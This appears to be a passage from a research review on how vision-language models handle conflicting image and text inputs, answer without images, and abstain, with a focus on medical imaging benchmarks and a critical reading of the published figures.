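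In the published version, Pezeshkpour and colleagues report scores across five models and the five subjects that range from +56.8, a strong lean towards the image, to −85.1, an even stronger lean towards the text. The lean may depend on how hard the problem is to solve from the text. In the polynomial problems, the text gives a formula and the picture shows the curve with its roots marked in red. Models mostly followed the formula for polynomials of degree one, such as 2x − 6, which are trivial to solve. From degree two upwards, where the algebra gets harder but the red dots stay just as easy to read, they increasingly followed the picture. Likewise, most models relied on the image alone for networks with 32 or more connections.

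Models may follow whichever source is easier to use. When asked which source was easier, the stronger models usually named the one they had followed. However, the Qwen models showed no clear trend on convexity, where difficulty was measured only by formula length. GPT-4o leaned towards the text for some spatial relations ("facing") and towards the image for others ("above"), which difficulty doesn't obviously explain.

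*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) also found exceptions to the supposed preference for text. It tested four small models by telling them to report either an image or a caption that contradicted it. Two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image.

If models rely on whichever input is easier to use, they may follow the text over the image in radiology, because an X-ray is hard to read and a sentence like "no pleural effusion" is easy.

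### The same passage, typed or as an image

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, changed only the format of a passage, giving it to 13 models either as ordinary text or as an image of that text in black letters on white. They first asked each model a question five times without a passage. If all five answers agreed, they kept the question and treated the answer as the model's parametric knowledge. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer and asked three more times.

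The external-source following rate, EFR, is the share of questions on which all three of these answers matched the passage. The normalised image-over-text gap, G, compares the rates for the two formats:

G = 100 × (EFR_image − EFR_text) / (EFR_image + EFR_text)

It runs from −100, where the model follows only text, to 100, where it follows only images. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConflictQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Lee and colleagues report a difference between the rates of 32.00 points and a gap of 42.86. Together these imply that the model followed about 53.3 per cent of the passages as images and 21.3 per cent as text:

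G = 100 × (53.3 − 21.3) / (53.3 + 21.3) = 100 × 32.0 / 74.6 ≈ 42.9

The model was therefore two and a half times as likely to accept a passage presented as a picture. Dividing by the sum of the two rates allows comparison between models that often follow passages and models that seldom do, but it can also make a trivial difference look large. For example, rates of 3 and 1 per cent would give a gap of 50.

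Claude is the extreme case. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on ConflictQA and nine had one on NQ-Swap, but seven of the nine gaps on each dataset were below 10. The two LLaVA models leaned towards text on both datasets.

The researchers then supplied two passages at once, one typed and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. When they reversed the order of the passages, 8 of the 13 models changed their preferred format on ConflictQA and 6 of 13 on NQ-Swap. (The paper's tables give different signs for one gap on each dataset, so each count may be one too low.) Seven of the eight on ConflictQA favoured whichever passage came last.

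A change of sign can be trivial, as when one model's gap on NQ-Swap went only from 0.94 to −0.77. A stable average can also hide many reversals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favored the image on average in both orders on both datasets, but reversing the order changed which passage it followed in about one case in six.

These results qualify but don't overturn the claim that models favour text. That claim conflates two comparisons, one between words and a scene, and the other between typed words and the same words in an image. Lee and colleagues tested only the second. Their work shows that a preference measured with one layout may reverse with another, but not that a model would favour an X-ray over a note. A hospital that replaced scanned referral letters with typed ones could therefore change a model's answers, even if the wording stayed the same.

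How models prepare images is part of the cause. When the researchers prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its gap on NQ-Swap moved from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's. Preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen2.5-VL does had little effect.

### Reordering a brain scan

The order of the images matters too. An MRI scan consists of many slices. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain MRI slices from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could answer with either diagnosis or "unsure".

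The researchers then reversed the slices, swapped the order in which the prompt names the two diagnoses, or reworded the prompt. None of these changes affects the medical evidence. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the answer changed on T2 scans, a type of MRI that shows swelling well.

| Model | Slices reversed | Diagnoses swapped in prompt | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
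| GPT-5.4 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.9 | 67.8 | 27.8 |

MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, did worst. Picking one of the three answers at random each time would change 66.7 per cent of them, so swapping two names in the prompt made MedGemma about as unstable as guessing. On scans taken with a contrast agent, which make this diagnosis easier, most rates were lower, but swapping the names still changed 59.1 per cent of MedGemma's answers. With only 90 patients, a difference of a few points between the other models means little.

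Reversing the order of the slices also led GPT-5.4 to report the tumour on the other side of the brain in up to 20.5 per cent of T2 cases, although the researchers had not mirrored any image. This error could matter more to a surgeon than the diagnosis.

Measuring only accuracy can hide such changes or even make them look good. When Khoramfar and colleagues rearranged the slices in T2 scans, 82.9 per cent of the changes in GPT-5.4's diagnosis corrected a wrong answer, so accuracy rose.

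*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for mammograms. Shuffling the answer options changed between 40 and 99 per cent of answers, depending on the model, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The 99 per cent figure overstates the effect of order, because that model mostly switched to a newly added "none of the above" or filler option. Rewording the question left most answers unchanged.

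### Notes from the wrong patient

A clinical note carries medical information, whereas order and format do not, so it is harder to say when a note should change an answer. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with their accompanying text. Half were normal, and the other half showed one of five abnormalities. The models correctly classified between 66 and 83 per cent of the X-rays as normal or abnormal.

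The researchers then replaced each text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell to between 17 and 34 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they kept the text and swapped the X-ray for one showing the opposite diagnosis, most models' answers hardly changed. GPT-5 still agreed with the text 82 per cent of the time.

Restrepo and colleagues measure the harm by the negative flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. They report a rate of 66 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But its accuracy on the 1,000 cases fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so at least 660 of about 830 correct answers became wrong, or roughly 80 per cent. The published figure looks like a share of all cases, and it understates the damage to correct answers.

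Still, following the text may have been reasonable. GPT-5 was right 67 per cent of the time from the X-ray alone and 83 per cent from the text alone. If we treat the two as independent, the X-ray gives odds of about 2 to 1 for one answer (0.67/0.33) and the text nearly 5 to 1 for the other (0.83/0.17). A model that reads X-rays poorly should defer to a note that is usually right, unless it has reason to suspect that the note belongs to someone else. The paper sometimes calls the text clinical history and sometimes a radiology report, which would state the findings outright and be even harder to dismiss. The worse failure is that nobody would learn of the contradiction, which a model could not have reported because the test allowed only "yes" or "no".

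In a separate experiment, the researchers added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, whose overall verdict was the opposite of the chest X-ray's. With all five added, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79 to 66 per cent and MedGemma 1.5's from 85 to 71. GPT-5 lost only two points and Gemini 3 Pro one. A healthy knee shouldn't affect a diagnosis of the lungs, so the losses from such reports are errors. But one of the five reports was of an earlier chest X-ray, which can be relevant.

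### Counting changed answers

Together, these studies suggest a test that a hospital could run on its own cases. The hospital would keep each image fixed, vary the text, its order and its format, and count how many answers change. It would then have to decide which changes are mistakes, which is harder.

Odds help to separate justified from unjustified effects of the text. In an invented example, a brain scan favours glioblastoma over metastasis by 3 to 1, but the patient's history of lung cancer multiplies the odds of metastasis over glioblastoma by 6. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 for metastasis, so the diagnosis should change. Swapping the two names in the prompt adds no evidence, so any change it causes is unjustified. The history also shouldn't change the description of the scan, such as the tumour's size or position, because the image is the same.

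| What varies while the image stays the same | What the answer should do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same input, run twice | Stay the same | Changes here show how unstable the model is anyway |
| Wording, order, or typed text against a scan of it | Stay the same | Any change beyond that level |
| An unrelated report is added | Stay the same | Any change beyond that level |
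| True, relevant history is added | Change where clinicians have decided beforehand that it should | Ignoring the history, or changing the description of the image |
| A note that contradicts the image | Report the contradiction | Adopting the note's version without comment |

The row on relevant history is essential because a model that ignored all text would pass every row above it. It is also the hardest row to prepare. *MC-CXR* (2026) tests ten models on chest X-rays, pairing each film with both reliable and misleading context from five kinds of source. Its reliable texts are authentic, but nobody confirmed that each one points to exactly the right answer, so some changed answers that look like errors may be reasonable. The models were also only 8.3 to 35.8 per cent accurate from the image alone, so some of the correct answers that changed after misleading text was added may have been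 lucky guesses.

Results should include the number of changed answers as well as the net effect on accuracy. If rewording a note changes 40 answers out of 500, 25 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 8 per cent of patients get a different answer. If two identical runs also differ on 10 answers, about 6 of those 8 points are due to the wording.

The test should combine variations because they interact. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of format often depended on the order, so the test should include at least both orders of each format the hospital uses.

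### Which repairs helped

Instructions in the prompt give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues told four commercial models to make sure their answers matched what they saw. Average accuracy after one false message rose by 4.4 to 8.6 points, but GPT-4o mini still reached only 22.9 per cent. Restrepo and colleagues told models to prioritise the X-ray over the text and saw no meaningful change. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to consider both passages together, an instruction meant to balance the two formats. When the image came first, the gap between the formats rose from 1.80 to 71.26, as the model leaned heavily towards one of them.

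Asking the model whether the image and text disagree works better, at least for strong models. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs and allowed "mismatch" as an answer. With the best of three methods for each subject, GPT-4o scored between 72.0 and 87.3 per cent, while Qwen2-VL 7B scored close to 50 per cent on several subjects. In one of the methods, the model answers from the image alone, then from the text alone, and then compares the two answers. GPT-4o scored 81.3 per cent on the network questions with this method, up from 67.6 per cent when simply asked for mismatches. But the method needs a model that can answer from either source alone, and in Restrepo and colleagues' tests two models did no better than chance on X-rays alone.

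Lee and colleagues achieved a moderate improvement with further training. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 2,620 examples of conflicts, it followed misleading images 83.26 per cent of the time, down from 92.89, and reliable ones slightly more often. The gap shrank from 73.82 to 52.04 when the typed passage came first, but barely changed when the image came first, going from −68.97 to −67.07. Another training method, which rewarded the model for preferring the true answer to the one in the image, increased the lean towards text when the image came first.

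For retrieved pages, Hong and colleagues propose a method that needs no additional training. The model writes a passage from what it learned in training, checks that passage and the retrieved ones against visible details in the picture, and gives less weight to sentences that have little to do with the question. The method beat existing ones by 3.3 to 6.4 points on three tests.

A hospital can also use the same order and format for everything it sends to the model. That would stop answers from changing with the layout, but the obvious layout doesn't always produce the most accurate answers. In the brain-scan study, GPT-5.4 did better on T2 scans, on average, when the slices were out of their natural order.

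## Answers that do not depend on the image

When Restrepo and colleagues swapped chest X-rays but kept the accompanying text, most models' answers hardly changed. Other researchers have asked models about images without sending any. A model's score on an image test without the images is its text-only baseline, which is surprisingly high on some medical tests.

### Describing images that nobody sent

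In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) sent models 200 open-ended questions about images without the images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. One is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". The only instruction the researchers added was "Answer based on the image", which they included with some questions that could pass for general knowledge.

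Asadi and colleagues call a response a mirage if it describes the non-existent image without any sign of doubt. They distinguish mirages from hallucinations, but this report counts mirages as hallucinations because no image supports them. GPT-5 judged the responses and classed a response as a mirage if it neither said the image was missing nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models tested produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time.

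Some of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on the same missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Ordinary instructions made mirages more common. When the researchers told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Adding a line that listed one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Models in consumer apps noticed the missing image more often, but the same line largely removed that advantage. Hospital software could easily add such a line automatically, even when an upload has failed.

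Later models still do this. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. It paired each question with the right image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, and a black image. The reported mirage rates run from 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of all questions, but a quarter of those questions came with the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75 per cent. The models therefore answered between 76 and 100 per cent of the questions that came with a black or unrelated image, when they should have abstained.

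Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran a similar test on ten open models with a more lenient judge, which accepted a response to a wrong image if it described what that image showed. Mirage rates still ranged from 45.0 to 88.2 per cent. The model with the lowest rate, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, produced mirages for 73.9 per cent of black images, 37.5 per cent of wrong images from the right field and 23.7 per cent of images from another field. So it did respond to what was in the picture, and it produced fewer mirages when the picture was obviously wrong than when it was black.

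Ahmed and colleagues also compared judgments made using the instructions from *Mirage* with human labels. The two agreed well on black images, which suggests that the rates in *Mirage* are roughly right, although this comparison used a different judge model.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues tested what kind of illness models invent by asking Gemini 3 Pro, 200 times each, to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart trace (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

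This evidence comes from one model and one prompt wording. The prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which invites the model to name a disease. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray when the image was missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image answers as if it had the most likely image for that question, and that medical images enter datasets because they show something noteworthy. That would explain the lean towards disease, but it remains a hypothesis.

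### How much of the score survives

A mirage in response to an open question is plainly an error. Benchmarks are harder to interpret, because most are multiple-choice and a model can pick the right option without claiming to see anything. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Five of the six prompts told the model that it must select an answer, so guessing was the only permitted response when the image was missing.

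Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their scores on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones near the top. These percentages exaggerate the role of clues in the text because they include lucky guesses. For example, the version of VQA-RAD used here, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scored 70 per cent with images and guessed at random without them would keep about 71 per cent of its score.

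The difference between the two scores is more informative:

image gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

*Mirage* gives enough detail to work it out for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers expert-level medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Image gain (points) |
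|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 |
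| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 |

The paper claims that the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case. In this table, that isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM, though the counts behind the table may come from a different run. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score without images and the highest score with them on all three benchmarks, so a better model doesn't necessarily rely more on the text.

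ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On the held-out test it ranked first, ahead of every frontier model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. In his reply, *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this as a sign that something is "deeply wrong", but he didn't retest the finding.

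The benchmark is flawed, at least as a measure of reading X-rays, because its questions follow patterns that a model can learn from other questions in the set. But the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, which the radiologists presumably had not seen. The small model's success also doesn't show whether the frontier models used the X-rays they received.

### When the prompt admits that the image is missing

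To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table with these instructions than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the instructions in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

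Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. The evidence for two modes is weak because it comes from one model and the researchers didn't examine its internals. The instruction to guess also asked for reasons, which may itself have changed some answers. Either way, the text-only baseline depends on the prompt, so testers should measure it with the same prompt they use with images. Otherwise, they may set it too low.

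### What a text-only baseline can't show

A high text-only baseline shows that a model can answer the questions from text, but not that it ignores the image when it has one. A doctor who guesses pneumonia from a cough and a fever can still read the X-ray when it arrives.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without images and 700 with them, an image gain of 10 points. It may look at the image only when the text leaves the answer open, or it may read every image, imperfectly, and find that most confirm the answer the text suggested. The scores would be identical, but the first behavior would be far more dangerous for a patient whose X-ray contradicts the answer the text suggests. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares responses with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image.

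Ahmed and colleagues explain mathematically why training may not prevent a model from ignoring images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average training loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), and for a model that ignores it, H(A | Q). The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference:

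H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the image completely settles a yes/no question, ignoring it adds 1 bit to the expected loss when the text leaves the odds even, 0.47 bits when the text makes "yes" 90 per cent likely, and only 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. Training on guessable questions therefore rewards a model only slightly for using the image, but since the reward isn't zero, this doesn't prove that trained models ignore the image.

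The gain also depends on the test and the settings. Ahmed and colleagues measured it for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten benchmarks. The average gain across models ranged from 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM to 77 on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents. The 1-point gain is far below the 17 to 40 points in the table above. The models and questions differed, and Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off long ones. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79 per cent of the questions without images and 38 per cent of those with them, so its results are weak evidence.

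### Swapping the image for one with a different answer

A stronger test is to replace the image with one that makes another option correct. In the example above, the tester would do this for the 600 questions that the model can answer from the text. A model that answers from the text will still give the old answer, whereas one that reads the image should change to the new one.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of Microsoft Research stress tests that included such a swap. The tests used two sets of multiple-choice medical cases, named after the journals JAMA and NEJM. The researchers removed the images from 1,141 JAMA and 743 NEJM cases, and then from 175 NEJM cases that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In another 40 cases, they replaced the image with one that fits a different option. Each cell gives the percentage of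 correct answers before and after the change.

| Model | JAMA, image removed | NEJM, image removed | 175 image-dependent cases, image removed | 40 cases, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
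| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 36.7 → 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 → 32.6 | 33.2 → 25.3 | not reported | not reported |

(DeepSeek-VL2's NEJM score with images comes from a larger set of 947 cases.)

Random guessing would get 20 per cent of the 175 cases right, but four of the five models with reported scores got between 33.7 and 37.7 per cent without the image. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 3.4 per cent because it often refused to answer, which is the better behaviour when the image is missing. These refusals increase the measured gain from adding the image, so testers should report them separately.

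The answer options seem to have supplied much of the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other cases, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7 to 20.0 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With images, its score rose from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent. People who write test questions tend to choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and a familiar set of options may also help a model recognise a question from its training data. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images to 32.0 per cent, a difference of only ten questions.

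Gu and colleagues take the lower scores after the swap as a sign that the models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. But their figures show that the strongest models used the images. If a model's answers didn't depend on the image, it could be right with the original or the replacement but not both, so its two scores could add up to at most 100 per cent. GPT-5's add up to 135, so it answered both versions correctly in at least 35 per cent of cases. The minimum is 29 per cent for o3, 28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for o4-mini. GPT-4o's scores add up to 78, so they don't show whether it used the images.

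The sample is small, and the scores don't show how many wrong answers after the swap repeated the old answer and how many came from misreading the new image. A good swap test would report the two separately. It would also need questions whose text fits both images. If the patient's history still suggests the original disease, the swap creates a knowledge conflict, and answering from the text may be reasonable.

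### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, used a weaker substitution. They selected 60 questions explicitly requiring an image from an Italian state exam for doctors, replaced the images with blank placeholders and ran each model ten times.

| Model | Real images (%) | Blank images (%) | Drop (points) |
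|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

With blank images, three of the models scored above 74.8 per cent, the average for human candidates in 2024 (who sat the full exam, not just these questions). The models' explanations often described findings that weren't there. Given a blank image instead of a chest X-ray, GPT-5 mini correctly identified the spots as ECG electrodes and cited their regular spacing.

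Felizzi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's drop of 27.9 points was largely due to refusals, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the model has the "strongest visual grounding". The drop shows that GPT-4o was more likely to detect a missing image, but not that it was better at using a real one. The other three drops are also too uncertain to rank the models, because the test had only 60 questions. Felizzi and colleagues recommend images of other diseases as a stronger test than blank images.

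### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing questions that models can answer from text. It has three essential steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

B-Clean has an optional step that trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and also removes the questions that model answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step, but B-Clean still removed 77.0 per cent of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3 per cent in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3 per cent in MMMU-Pro.

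Many of the questions that B-Clean discarded were probably fine. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent of the time, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of a flawless benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule with five models, and it flagged 61.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9 per cent expected from pure guessing. It flagged 17.5 per cent of open-ended questions, a more meaningful figure because guesses at these are rarely right.

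The questions left after cleaning are also an unrepresentative sample. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly from the text alone, so when the text still influenced its answer, that answer was likely to be wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the cleaning.

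B-Clean also changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which its developers see as a sign that text had distorted the original order. But both times GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and their cleaned scores differed by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Keeping every question and publishing the text-only baseline next to the score would lose much less information than removing questions.

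### How to read a published score

An image benchmark score is evidence of visual ability only to the extent that it exceeds the same model's text-only baseline, measured with the same prompt and with refusals counted separately. If the developer publishes no baseline, readers can't tell how much of the score came from the images. A small gain over the baseline doesn't prove that the model ignores images, but it is a reason to demand a swap test before relying on the score.

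The gain from adding images also has to be judged against the largest gain possible. GPT-5 scored 86.6 per cent on JAMA with images and 82.9 per cent without them, so the images added 3.7 of a possible 17.1 points. On NEJM, it scored 80.9 per cent with images and 67.6 per cent without them, a gain of 13.3 out of a possible 32.4 points. The NEJM result is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images, even though the score is lower.

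## Declining to answer when the image does not settle the question

Carragher and colleagues built SegSub to test whether vision-language models detect when an intact image doesn't show what the question is about, or when two images contradict each other. Both problems are much harder for software to detect than a missing upload, which a line of code can catch.

### Editing the answer out of a photograph

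The researchers started from questions and photographs in three public datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the object that mattered for each question, and a segmentation program traced its outline. Another program then either replaced the object with plausible background or changed its colour or shape. A small Qwen model compared each edited picture with its original and discarded failed edits, keeping about 35,000 of more than 200,000.

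| Test | Edit | Right response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object | New colour or shape | Give the new colour or shape | Models gave the old answer about 20% of the time |
| Missing evidence | Object removed | Say that the image doesn't show it | Models did so in under 30% of cases |
| Contradictory images | Object altered in one of two pictures that show it | Say that the question has no clear answer | Models did so in under 1% of cases |

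Carragher and colleagues call the middle row "counterfactual conflicts". They tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Phi-3 Vision, Qwen2-VL 7B and GPT-4o mini. When given two contradictory pictures, the models without extra training tended to pick one of the two answers at random. If a model did the same with two chest X-rays, only one of which shows a pacemaker, its report would depend on chance and the reader would not learn of the discrepancy.

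One pair of examples suggests that models invent a missing object when the rest of the scene implies it. The researchers removed a baseball bat from two photographs and asked ChatGPT "What is he holding?" One photograph shows a child standing in a field, and ChatGPT replied that no object was clearly visible in his hands. The other shows a batsman in a numbered jersey in front of a stadium full of fans, and ChatGPT replied that he was holding a baseball bat and preparing to swing.

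Neither picture shows a bat, but the stadium makes "a bat" a far more likely answer. To check for a general pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rate from 1 to 10 how naturally each question arises from its picture. The higher the rating, the less often models recognised that the object was missing. This may be especially risky with medical images, because anatomy is so regular. For example, in a scan of a patient who has had a kidney removed, the surrounding anatomy still suggests a kidney.

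### How much of this is measurement error

Two people checked 100 edited images of each type and judged only 76 per cent of the labels for altered objects correct. If an edit didn't visibly change the colour, the old answer is still right, but the test counts it as a failure. With 24 per cent of the labels wrong, such cases could explain much of the 20 per cent, but probably not all of it, since some faulty edits must have produced a third colour instead.

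The 20 per cent figure may also make models look better than they are. Carragher and colleagues conclude that models are largely robust to conflicts with their parametric knowledge, but they didn't first check what answers each model had memorised. For example, one question is about the colour of the horse that a particular athlete rode at the 2008 Olympics. A small model is unlikely to have memorised that, so the image is unlikely to conflict with its memory. The much worse results on extra legs and stripes come from pictures where the models had demonstrably memorised the usual answer.

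The labels for removed objects were more accurate, at 87 to 93 per cent, but the scoring was crude. The researchers searched each response for phrases such as "not visible" and "not enough". A good answer such as "His hands are empty" would count as a failure because it contains none of the listed phrases. Label errors alone cannot explain the low result for contradictory images, since the raters judged 82 per cent of those labels correct.

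Further training on the edited images taught the models to abstain when an object was missing. To check whether the models were just detecting traces of editing, the researchers paired questions with random unedited photographs. On one dataset, Qwen2-VL abstained 80 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent before training. On another, it reached only 28 per cent, and Phi-3 fell from 37 to 27 per cent. The paper describes this task as trivial even for the untrained models, but their abstention rates of 0 to 37 per cent don't support that.

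Training also made the models abstain so often on ordinary questions with two images that their accuracy on these questions became extremely low. They may have learned to abstain whenever they see two images, which is a much simpler rule than checking whether the images agree.

### Newer models and a radiologist

SegSub tested models from 2023 and 2024. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, on 300 medical cases. Radiologists wrote trap questions whose premise the image contradicts. For example, a question might ask how large a tumour is when the scan shows none. Each question has five options, one of which rejects the premise, and choosing any other counts as a silent failure. A radiologist who had not helped build the test also took it.

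| | Original questions correct (%) | Silent failures on traps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.3 | 62.8 |

The newer models recognise bad questions far more often than the models in SegSub did, but the two tests aren't comparable. The newer test listed the right response among the options, whereas a user who asks about a non-existent tumour gives no hint that the question is wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to safety. Gemini 3 Flash scored four points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the original questions but failed to recognise many more of the bad ones. On the cases where an error could do the most harm, Claude Opus 4.7 failed silently 28.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4o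 68.9 per cent. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. The human figure comes from a single person.

Jiang and colleagues also greyed out the part of each image that holds the answer, in which case the right option is to say that the evidence is insufficient. Unfortunately, their composite score gave the tested models no credit for this. One of its three components is supposed to measure reliance on the image:

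grounding = ½ × [(A_region − A_masked + 50) + A_masked] = ½ × (A_region + 50)

A_region is accuracy when only the relevant part of the image is visible, and A_masked is accuracy when that part is hidden. A_masked cancels out of the grounding score unless the formula's inner bracket reaches its caps of 0 or 100, which doesn't happen in any of the published results. Two models with the same A_region therefore get the same grounding score, even if one notices a hidden region twice as often as the other, so the silent-failure rate is more informative.

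### Coverage and selective error

A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on SegSub's missing-evidence questions and be useless. Any test of abstention therefore needs two figures. Coverage is the share of cases in which a model answers instead of abstaining. Selective error is the share of wrong answers among the cases it chose to answer. If g(x) is 1 when the model answers case x and 0 when it abstains, then

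coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective error = P(answer is wrong | g(x) = 1)

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which uses the same definitions for image tasks, traces selective prediction back to work by Chow in 1957.

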